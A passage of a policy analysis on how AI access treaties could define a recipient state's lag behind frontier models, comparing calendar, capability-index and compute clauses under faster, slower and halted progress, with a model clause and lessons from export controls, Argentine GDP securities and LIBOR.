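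The choice of baseline can matter as much as the methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, trained with more compute every year. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters.

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as the paper assumes, effective compute grows by a factor of 6.7 with the LSTM baseline (4.1 × 1.63) and 4.1 with the ordinary Transformer baseline. A model then falls tenfold behind after 14.5 months with the LSTM baseline, or nearly 20 with the Transformer. A supplier would propose the Transformer because it could then keep each model to itself for five months longer. The Transformer is also the more sensible baseline, since nobody builds frontier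 models from LSTMs.

The value of A also depends on the task used to measure it. In Patel and Han's largest runs, a newer recipe called NeoX did worse on the benchmarks than the GPT-2 recipe from 2019, but was better at predicting a set of educational web text. Its A relative to GPT-2 is therefore below 1 by the first measure and above 1 by the second, though noise in the benchmark may explain the difference. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, also did worse than an older collection of web pages. The benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English prose, so they may barely measure the benefit of this specialized material, which a ministry of justice might value more.

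Whoever controls the test conditions also has more leverage than under a plain index clause, because the formula turns small differences in score into large differences in effective compute. With k at 0.168, if a frontier model scores 0.1 units too low, the formula understates its effective compute by 45%. That equals only about two months of progress at the frontier, though 45% less compute sounds like a different class of model.

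Parties that still want to use effective compute should name a baseline recipe, a dataset, a set of tasks and a token budget in the annex. The laboratory would train the baseline at several sizes, plot score against compute, and use the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match each model. With the 20,000 chips from the earlier example, a baseline run of 10²³ FLOP takes less than four hours and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about two weeks. If the frontier's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory has to extrapolate the curve to 80 times the compute of its largest baseline run. The parties should agree on the extrapolation formula before they know whom it favours.

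## Testing each definition against faster, slower and halted progress

A twelve-month delay and a fixed gap in capability can be equivalent when the parties sign, but they diverge if progress speeds up or slows down. One simple way to calculate the difference is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

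If horizons double every D months, a delay of L months leaves the recipient behind by a factor of 2^(L/D). A twelve-month delay is therefore a factor of 3.3 at the old pace (2^(12/7)) and 10 at the new one (2^(12/3.6)). Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the frontier horizon is 27 hours, the recipient's model would have a horizon of about 8 hours at the old pace but less than 3 at the new one.

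A fixed fourfold gap is two doublings, which take 14 months at the old pace and 7.2 months at the new one. If progress instead slowed to one doubling every 14 months, the gap produced by a twelve-month delay would shrink to a factor of 1.8, and a fourfold gap would correspond to a delay of 28 months.

### Four clauses on three paths

The same test works for all four kinds of clause. Suppose the agreement lets the recipient use models that meet one of these limits:

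- The model came out at least twelve months ago.
- Its time horizon is at most a quarter of the frontier's.
- It took at most a quarter of the frontier's training compute.
- It has at most a tenth of the frontier's effective compute.

The second limit is a proxy for an index clause. Ho and colleagues found that scores on their index track the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely, so a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed ratio of horizons. A fourfold ratio corresponds to a gap of about 0.38 points.

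On the steady path, horizons and training compute both double every 7 months, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 8 months. On the fast path, horizons double every 3.6 months, but training compute grows no faster than on the steady path. On the third path, the supplier's companies release nothing new for twelve months. For simplicity, we assume that outside that pause the companies constantly release slightly larger and better models, and that the supplier never gives more than it must.

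Each cell gives the ratio of the frontier model's horizon to the recipient's, then the time-equivalent lag. The fast column applies once the recipient's model also dates from the fast period.

| Limit | Steady progress | Nearly doubled speed | End of a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months since release | 3.3; 12 months | 10; 12 months | 1; no lag |
| A quarter of the time horizon | 4; 14 months | 4; 7.2 months | 4; 26 months |
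| A quarter of the training compute | 4; 14 months | 15; 14 months | 4; 26 months |
| A tenth of the effective compute | 3.4; 12.4 months | 3.4; 6.4 months | 3.4; 24.4 months |

In the steady column, training compute takes 14 months (two doublings) to grow fourfold, and horizons also double twice in that time. Effective compute doubles 1/7 + 1/8 = 0.268 times a month, so a tenfold increase, or 3.32 doublings, takes 12.4 months. Over those 12.4 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12.4/7) = 3.4.

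In the fast column, the training-compute gap still lasts 14 months, but horizons grow about 15-fold in that time (2^(14/3.6)). Effective compute rises with capability by definition, so it also grows 1.94 times as fast (7 ÷ 3.6). The tenfold effective-compute gap therefore lasts 6.4 months, and the ratio of horizons stays at 3.4.

During the halt, a recipient with a calendar clause moves up through the previous year's models and reaches the frontier at the end. A recipient with any of the other three clauses is entitled to nothing new. It stays as far behind in capability as before, but its lag in calendar time grows by twelve months.

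The calendar clause puts the recipient at a disadvantage once releases resume. If they resume in month 12, the recipient isn't due the first new model until month 24. It spends the second year with the same model while the gap reopens to a factor of 3.3.

A calendar clause therefore makes the recipient bear the risk of faster progress and the supplier the risk of a slowdown or halt. A clause based on an index or on effective compute reverses these risks. If progress doubles in speed, the supplier has to hand models over in half the time, and if it stops, the recipient could wait indefinitely for an upgrade. A clause that converts an index gap into months allocates the risks as a calendar clause does.

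The training-compute clause is the worst one here for the recipient, who loses under it whether progress speeds up or halts. That result depends on why progress speeds up. If extra computing power caused all of the acceleration, training compute would have to double about every 2.5 months. A fourfold gap in training compute would then last only 5 months and leave a ratio of 2.6, so the supplier would bear the risk.

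The result of a halt also depends on what stops. If companies only stop building models stronger than the present frontier, they can still build better small ones. After a year, improved methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 (2^(12/8)). A new model trained with a quarter of the frontier model's compute would then have about 70% of the frontier model's effective compute, and the ratio of horizons would fall from 4 to about 1.2. The recipient would be entitled to the new model under the training-compute clause but not under the index or effective-compute clause.

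### Evidence on the current pace

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen repeatedly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave about 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Part of the fall could come from changes in METR's tasks, since an earlier revision of the tasks alone had shortened the estimate. Uncertainty about human completion times matters less. ErnestScribbler found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, although METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

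The most detailed evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

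The cause of the acceleration matters for a training-compute clause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. This resembles the fast path in the table, on which a recipient with a training-compute clause falls 15 times behind.

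Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, in an interview published on November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is a company's account of its own work, so it carries less weight than METR's outside assessment of Anthropic.

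In a September interview, before METR's report came out, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said that the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding tool was doubling every month, but even that growth might partly reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT.

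Progress at the frontier has probably sped up since 2025, at least on tasks with checkable answers, though not necessarily at every company. If the reference frontier is the best model from any of the supplier's companies, one fast company is enough to put a recipient with a calendar clause further behind in capability.

### Detecting a change of pace

In principle, an index can reveal a doubling of speed quickly. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a record-setting model comes out every two months, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the measured slope is

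s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the scatter, t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. With three models, in months 0, 2 and 4, this gives 1.5 ÷ √8 = 0.53 points a month, or 6.4 a year. If the speed doubles, the slope rises by 14 points a year, more than twice the standard error, so the laboratory could notice within four months. A 30% speed-up adds only 4.2 points a year, and the laboratory would need six models and about ten months to detect it with similar confidence.

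METR had about a year of data on Anthropic, and its result was much less certain than this calculation suggests. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain that difference, METR suggested that the calculation may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

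These choices greatly affect any clause that depends on the pace. An index gap that took twelve months to cross at the old rate would now take 6.3 months by the central estimate, 8.6 by the estimate for all developers, and from 4.1 to 10.9 across METR's analyses. A limit stated only in points avoids the dispute, because the laboratory can measure the gap without knowing how fast the frontier is moving.

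Time horizons are noisier for individual models. In January METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, about 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The two point estimates imply a doubling time of under two months, but their intervals overlap so widely that the pair can't establish a change of pace. In January Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

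Whether progress has accelerated past a threshold can be disputed, as it was for Anthropic's own threshold. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, but it based this on what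 it expected from future models.

So Anthropic took almost four months to declare that it had met the threshold, even with an outside evaluator working inside the company for most of that time. A recipient state would probably have even less evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. If the lag shortens only when progress doubles in speed, the supplier has a strong incentive to report a speedup just below that, such as 1.9 times.

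### Acceleration that keeps increasing

In the table, progress speeds up once and then holds its new pace. If AI models help to build better models, the pace may instead keep rising. Cotra describes a simple extrapolation in which this leads to superintelligence within a year.

Gan models such a period in the paper on agreements to pause. The period begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. Gan's equations can be used to test both kinds of clause.

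With a twelve-month delay, the recipient trails the frontier by 29% of the scale in month 12. In month 18, the frontier reaches the top of the scale, while the recipient has the model from month 6, which is a tenth of the way up. The gap is then 90% of the scale, even though the supplier has delivered every model on time.

A fixed gap of a tenth of the scale would protect the recipient but become unworkable for the supplier. In this invented scenario, the frontier takes about six months to climb the first tenth and ten days to climb the last. By the end, the supplier would have to deliver an upgrade of that size about every ten days, and the agreed laboratory would have to measure each one, which no laboratory could do with the procedures that METR or CAISI use today. Any path on which progress keeps accelerating would cause the same problems for both clauses.

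### A halt followed by withdrawal

A supplier that halts will also want to know how long it would stay ahead if the recipient left the agreement and resumed development. In Gan's model, a follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. After the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mainly through its own slower research.

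In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, the follower needs twice as long to catch up as its lag suggests. A follower six months behind would need twelve months.

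Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the judgements of the AI Futures Project and chose the diffusion rate to fit them, so the twelve-month figure is an assumption rather than a finding of the model. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks as a pause goes on, even though the capability gap stays the same. Gan assumes that both sides' computing power doubles every six months, even while they train no stronger models, and that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. A follower that breaks the pause after twelve months then catches up in 8.6 months, and one that breaks it after 24 months catches up in 5.7.

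For a recipient that has stopped developing, this matters only if it withdraws, and it would then probably have to start from an old model of its own. Gan also gives a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. Under this formula, a recipient that is two years of progress behind and has a quarter of the leader's compute would need about 16 months to catch up if it began at the start of a joint halt, but only 5.5 months if it began two years in. A supplier that fears withdrawal should therefore track how many advanced chips the recipient is acquiring, which no lag term measures.

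A lag measured in months can also mislead a supplier that is deciding whether to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how large the gap between the US and China would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese models' abilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those that depend on the US, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. Chinese developers will slow down when American ones do if most of their progress depends on the US, but they will keep closing the gap if most of it is domestic. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to reduce.

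The definition also affects how the agreement compares with the recipient's alternatives. Suppose the supplier halts while an independent developer, six months behind, keeps releasing open models and catches up in a year, as in Gan's calibration. A recipient with a fixed fourfold gap could soon download a better model than the one it receives under the agreement. Under a calendar clause, it would have less reason to leave, because it would receive the frontier model by the time the independent developer caught up.

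Whether the supplier can accept this depends on how quickly it could rebuild its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. A leading American lab has around 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Gan's square-root assumption gives the same figure. Parrack calls the analysis preliminary, but a supplier in that position could let a calendar gap close during a halt and expect to reopen it afterwards. In the meantime, it could also run far more copies of the same model.

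### The practical value of a fixed gap

A clause that keeps the gap constant in index points may not keep its practical value constant. The spacing of an index comes from a statistical model of test results, so ten points at the top of the scale may be worth more or less to a ministry than ten points at the bottom.

As a rough approximation, suppose a model's odds of completing a task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length, so that it succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. The table compares a fourfold gap in horizon at two levels, listing the recipient's success rate before the frontier model's.

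| Length of task | Horizons of 1 and 4 hours | Horizons of 16 and 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% and 80% | 94% and 98% |
| 16 hours | 6% and 20% | 50% and 80% |
| 100 hours | 1% and 4% | 14% and 39% |

As both models improve under the same clause, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about four for an office that needs help with one-hour tasks, but grows from three points to 25 for an engineering firm with 100-hour projects.

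Even on short tasks, the remaining difference can matter if nobody checks the work. The recipient's model in the right-hand column fails about four times as often as the frontier model on one-hour tasks. If a process requires 20 such tasks in a row to succeed, and failures are independent, the recipient's model completes it about 30% of the time and the frontier model about 73%.

Real success rates don't follow such a simple rule, especially on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. On longer tasks, Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so equal ratios between horizons may represent roughly equal steps in difficulty, at least on METR's software tasks. How much those steps matter depends on the recipient. One that mainly wants AI for routine office work may be able to accept a wider gap as models improve, while one that worries about cyberattacks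 or industrial competition should expect even a constant gap to do more harm once the frontier model can handle long projects that its own model cannot.

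## Writing the clause: combined measures, the measurer and later revision

A clause that counts only months leaves the recipient further behind in capability if progress speeds up, while one that counts only index points can leave it waiting indefinitely if progress halts. The parties can combine the two by setting a normal delivery date in calendar time and using the index to adjust it within limits.

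### A model clause

The text below is an illustration written for this reference. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are only starting points for negotiation. It assumes a register of models, an independent laboratory, and an index with the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch's index.

> 1. The supplier shall give the recipient access to each registered model twelve months after its general release.
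> 2. Within 30 days of each release that raises the reference frontier, the laboratory shall measure how far the best model already supplied is below that frontier on Version 1 of the index. If the gap exceeds 20 points, the supplier shall, within another 30 days, provide the oldest registered model that reduces it to 20 points or less. If that model is less than three months old, the supplier shall instead provide the best model that is at least three months old.
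> 3. The supplier may postpone delivery under Article 1 while the laboratory finds the model less than 8 points below the reference frontier.
> 4. The supplier shall provide every registered model no later than eighteen months after its general release.
> 5. For Articles 2 and 3, the gap is the upper end of the laboratory's 90% range.
> 6. If the laboratory cannot publish a valid result in time, Articles 2 and 3 do not apply until it does. If the supplier caused the failure, the period in Article 1 is reduced to nine months until the laboratory publishes a valid result.
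> 7. Annex 1 fixes the tests, weights, anchor models and code of Version 1. A new version takes effect only on a review date, with the limits in Articles 2 and 3 converted to its scale.
> 8. If a party disputes a result, the supplier shall continue all existing service and provide the disputed model at a quarter of the agreed volume from the date it is due under that result. A panel shall decide within 45 days of the objection. If the panel finds for the recipient, the supplier shall provide the next model earlier by the number of days lost.

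Article 1 usually sets the lag. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a twelve-month delay leaves the recipient 14 points behind, and waiting for the next model adds about two more if releases come every two months. A three-point margin of error brings the total to 19, below the 20-point limit, so Article 2 has no effect unless the frontier speeds up or jumps. The three-month rule protects the supplier if a single release is so strong that every older model is more than 20 points behind it.

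Article 3 covers the opposite case. With the same margin of error, the supplier can postpone delivery only if the measured gap is under five points, meaning the frontier has risen by less than five points since the model came out. Article 4 limits how long the postponement can last.

Article 5 makes the supplier bear the uncertainty in both cases, which gives it a reason to allow thorough tests. When progress is fast, a supplier gains if the index fails, because the recipient loses its right to early delivery. The nine-month period in Article 6 removes most of that gain. A recipient could also gain by obstructing the tests during a halt, because the supplier would lose its right to postpone. The supplier may therefore want a matching penalty of fifteen months.

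### "The earlier of" and "the later of"

If the clause adds a second date, "the earlier of" can only bring delivery forward, which helps the recipient, while "the later of" can only delay it, which helps the supplier. The table shows a model's age in months when the recipient becomes entitled to it. It assumes constant small releases and a three-point margin of error, which reduces the 20-point limit to a measured gap of 17. It excludes testing and delivery, which can add up to two months under Article 2.

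| Rule | Frontier rises 14 points a year | 28 points a year | Frontier halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 17-point gap | 14.6 | 7.3 | never |
| The earlier of the two | 12 | 7.3 | 12 |
| The later of the two | 14.6 | 12 | never |
| Model clause | 12 | 7.3 | 18 |

The model clause uses both. Call the twelve-month date C, the date on which the model falls far enough behind to end any postponement M, the early-delivery date E and the outer date O. The due date is then

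min(E, O, max(C, M))

where "min" means the earliest date and "max" the latest. The order matters. If the supplier's lawyers move "the later of" to the outside, the rule becomes max(M, min(E, O, C)). During a halt M never arrives, so the model never falls due, although the text still contains an outer date. A drafter should work through a halt with actual dates before accepting a sentence that contains both phrases.

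### A dispute over two versions

Suppose the supplier's companies have released four models. Because one test in Version 1 is close to saturation, the laboratory has also scored them on a trial Version 2.

| Model | General release | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 1, 2027 | 150 | 150 |
| B | June 1, 2027 | 156 | 153 |
| C | October 1, 2027 | 163 | 160 |
| D | February 15, 2028 | 169 | 165 |

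The recipient receives A on February 1, 2028. Two weeks later, D raises the frontier, and on March 1 the laboratory reports that A is 19 points behind the frontier on Version 1, with a range of 16 to 22. The upper end exceeds 20, so Article 2 applies. B is the oldest model that meets the limit, at 13 points behind with a range of 10 to 16, and is now due on March 31 instead of June 1.

On March 10 the supplier objects because the gap between A and D on Version 2 is only 15 points (range 12 to 18), which is within the limit. The supplier argues that Version 2 is more accurate, which may be true. But under Article 7 no new version can take effect before the review date, July 1 in this example, and the 20-point limit was set for Version 1.

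From March 31 the recipient has B at a quarter of the agreed volume. The panel decides in the recipient's favour on April 24, the last day allowed, and full service begins. The recipient has lost 24 days, so C falls due on September 7 instead of October 1. If the supplier had won, it could have withdrawn B until June 1. It could not have undone what the recipient had already learned from the model, so Article 8 restricts the volume.

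The outer date would matter later if the companies released nothing better than D. On February 15, 2029, D would be twelve months old but still the frontier, so the supplier could postpone access to it, but only until August 15.

### Who measures

The supplier's own institute is the easiest choice of measurer. In the United States this would be CAISI, which can already test American models without their system-level safeguards. But the recipient would have to take its findings on trust.

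A joint team partly solves that problem, and the assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can work this way quickly. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on July 23. They ran only a selection of public and private tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

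The two institutes published one set of figures and one conclusion. That was easier because they were testing a third country's model and neither government owed the other anything that depended on the score. Under an access agreement, half of the team would want a small gap and the other half a large one. Each half should therefore keep the full records of every test and have the right to publish its own calculation. The week-long turnaround was for a preliminary result on a few tests, so thirty days for a full index would be tight.

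A private index maker is independent of both governments, but it has its own funders and clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million since 2022, or about 96% of the donations it lists with amounts. The total includes $22.7 million in October 2026. Smaller donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and for the EU's AI Office and the British government. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, though Epoch AI has full rights to the index and publishes its code.

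Several of the companies whose models Epoch AI would rank have been its clients, and a recipient could reasonably object. These ties aren't evidence of bias, and Epoch AI discloses them, doesn't lobby, and considers editorial independence when it chooses clients. Relying on one donor also means the index could stop if the grants do. The parties could reduce that risk by paying for a frozen edition and giving a second institution the code and data.

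Epoch AI also has no duty to keep the index stable for a treaty that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to keep the two anchor models at 130 and 150 as new benchmarks were added, but the index's current page warns that Epoch AI may revisit those values. Epoch AI has since also replaced what it calls the "previous, frequentist approach" with the Bayesian one described in its *Methodology*, which directly produces a range of plausible values for each model.

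The fourth option is a panel that uses secret tests from both sides. The supplier and the recipient each write half the tests, file hashes of them, and hand the tests to a laboratory that neither controls. The supplier can still reduce the measured gap by writing tests that show little difference, for example because they are too easy. If the gap is 8 points on the supplier's tests and 32 on the recipient's, the average is 20. If the supplier instead writes tests on which the gap is only 2, the average falls to 17. The laboratory should therefore accept a test only if it clearly separates a fixed set of older models, and each side should be able to strike out a third of the other's tests without giving reasons.

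| Measurer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's institute | Access to models without safeguards | Belongs to one party |
| Joint team | Both sides see the raw results | Can deadlock |
| Private index maker | Existing data on many models | Own funders, clients and revisions |
| Panel with tests from both sides | Neither side chooses the whole test | Expensive, and each side writes tests that suit it |

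If the parties can afford it, the panel is the best source for the official score, with a joint team watching the tests. A private index is more useful as a check and a fallback if the panel fails.

### Export limits on fast computers

Governments and markets have often written a measure into a rule and then seen it go out of date. The United States used to require licences to export computers above a fixed number of MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China, India and Russia. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that this limit had been revised seven times since 1993 and raised almost a thousandfold in total.

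| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Until January 2002 | 85,000 |
| From January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures come from earlier GAO reports. In the 17 months from August 2000 to January 2002, the limit rose by a factor of 6.8.

The government justified the last increase by predicting that servers close to the new limit would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. GAO also found little analysis of military uses and no adequate assessment of the effect on national security, though the law required both.

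The unit, MTOPS, was also out of date. GAO had recommended work on new measures in 2000, and reported in 2002 that neither government nor industry still considered MTOPS valid. The Commerce Department replied that replacing it would require changing the law. By 2006 the government had switched to Weighted TeraFlops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

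An access agreement should therefore put the unit in an annex that the parties can amend without ratifying a new treaty, and changes should be based on tests rather than industry forecasts. The comparison with the American rule is imperfect, because that rule was a ceiling on exports and gave no buyer a right to anything below it. The United States could also change it alone, as it did in 2002, when the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 33-country forum on such controls, stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. A lag term also moves with the frontier automatically, so it needs fewer revisions than a fixed number of MTOPS.

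### Argentina's GDP-linked securities

A change in a statistical series cost Argentina more than a billion euros. The country issued securities in 2005 and 2010 as part of a debt restructuring. They paid holders only in years when Argentina's gross domestic product (GDP) was above a planned level and grew faster than planned. The planned figures were in 1993 prices. One short provision covered rebasing, in which the statistics office periodically moves to a newer price year and updates what it counts.

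In March 2014 the office published GDP for 2013 in 2004 prices. Growth on the new series was 2.93%. Argentina multiplied every figure in the plan by the same factor, which left planned growth for 2013 at 3.22%, and announced that it owed nothing. Investors argued that the provision required a new factor every year. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), the Court of Appeal agreed with them and upheld an order to pay about €1.33 billion for 2013 alone. An earlier Court of Appeal judgment records a further €233 million in interest.

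The algebra shows how much depended on one word. The provision multiplied the planned figure B for "such" year by the ratio of actual GDP in new prices to actual GDP in 1993 prices. If "such" year is the current year, the test for the level of GDP is

GDP(new) > B × GDP(new) ÷ GDP(1993)

GDP(new) cancels, leaving GDP(1993) > B, and the same happens with growth. On the investors' reading, the securities therefore stay on the 1993 series until they expire in 2035, whatever series Argentina officially uses. The court accepted that other methods might have been economically preferable, but held that the wording was clear.

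The two series could differ widely. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% on the old series and 3.10% on the new one. The Court of Appeal also noted that timing mattered. The office had already published three quarters of 2013 on the old series and had the data for the fourth. If it had waited one more year to switch, Argentina would have owed the payment even on its own reading. The judges thought investors had good reason not to leave such a choice to the debtor.

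The supplier in the hypothetical dispute above did something similar when it compared a gap measured under Version 2 with a limit set under Version 1. An agreement can avoid this by setting the switching date in advance and converting the limits to the new version.

An AI access agreement can't copy the investors' solution, though. A statistics office can go on calculating GDP in 1993 prices at modest cost, and the court held that Argentina had an implied duty to do so. But an AI index frozen in 2026 would stop working as its tests saturated. Argentina could also pay with interest almost ten years after it had refused, whereas a state that should have had a model in 2028 can't recover the lost use of it by winning its case ten years later.

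### The end of LIBOR

Replacing a measure is harder if the contracts don't say what comes next. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate that loans, bonds and derivatives around the world used as a reference. It was based on few actual transactions, and investigations into manipulation and false reporting exposed its weaknesses (ARRC, 2023). The source is the closing report of the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, which the Federal Reserve convened to manage the move away from LIBOR in the United States.

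ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) estimated that roughly $223 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR at the end of 2020, and that $74 trillion of these would run past June 2023, when the rate was due to end. According to ABA Banking Journal, ARRC found that most contracts did not seem to have been written with a permanent end to the rate in mind, and that their fallbacks would not make economic sense if it ended. Randal Quarles of the Federal Reserve warned in a speech quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2021) that many had no effective means of replacing the rate.

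Derivatives made up more than 90% of the $74 trillion and were easier to amend, because clearing houses could change their rules for all contracts at once and other parties could sign an industry protocol that inserted the same fallback into their existing contracts. About $5 trillion in other products was harder to amend. The New York Fed's *Fallback Contract Language* describes how ARRC's model wording became a template for proposed legislation in New York, parts of which later contributed to a federal law. Even then, three versions of the dollar rate continued in synthetic form after June 2023 and were due to end in September 2024 (Financial Stability Board, 2023).

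An agreement between two states needs a fallback from the start, because no legislature above them could add one later. The states also have less time to prepare a replacement, since an AI test may saturate in one to three years, while the Financial Stability Board counted a decade of preparation for the end of LIBOR. They should expect to replace parts of their index repeatedly, whereas LIBOR needed replacing once. The protocol is still worth copying if a supplier has agreements with several recipients, because one amendment could update them all.

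Manifold's online prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has a fallback rule that would be inadequate in an access agreement. If Epoch AI changes its method, the latest official scores count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the bets may make whatever adjustment seems appropriate. That discretion may be acceptable for a bet, but in an agreement it would let one official decide who is in breach.

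### Rules for revising the index

The version of the measure in force on the day of a test should govern the result, even if a panel considers the result months later. A version number alone wouldn't let the laboratory repeat the calculation, so both states should also hold a copy of the frozen version's code and scores. The supplier should keep the weights of about twenty older models available so that the laboratory can test those models on new questions after the companies have retired them.

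New versions should take effect once a year, on a date set in the treaty. The laboratory should announce the content six months ahead and publish scores on both versions in the meantime. A fixed date prevents either side from timing the change as Argentina could. The two sets of scores also show how to convert the limits, and the invented scores illustrate how much can depend on the conversion method.

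| Basis of conversion | Version 1 gap | Version 2 gap | New equivalent of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and D | 19 | 15 | 15.8 |
| Models B and D | 13 | 12 | 18.5 |
| Straight line through all four | – | – | 16.3 |

The upper end of the range for A's gap on Version 2 was 18 points. The supplier would have to deliver B early under the first and third conversions but not under the second. The treaty should therefore specify the third method and the models it uses, such as every model released in the previous two years. The slope of the line in this example is 0.815, so the 8-point limit in Article 3 becomes 6.5 points.

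A saturation trigger can start the replacement of a test before it fails. Suppose the laboratory has to begin work on a successor when the frontier model scores 80%, and has to stop using the old test to measure the gap when the supplied model reaches the same score. With a lag of about twelve months, the laboratory has roughly a year to build the new test and run it alongside the old one, though less if progress speeds up. The index should also require a minimum number of useful tests, say six on which the frontier model scores between 20% and 80%. With fewer, the result is invalid and only the calendar measure applies.

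Errors need a separate rule because they can't always wait for a review date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported on May 11, 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics benchmark's problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so a recipient of OpenAI's models might have objected to its use even without the errors.

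For a month, then, the test had known serious faults and no replacement. An agreement could suspend a test as soon as the laboratory confirms errors in more than 5% of its questions, and calculate the index from the remaining tests. Smaller corrections can wait for the next version. Because Epoch AI kept the first version available, a laboratory could still run the same models on both versions and see how much the errors had affected the scores.

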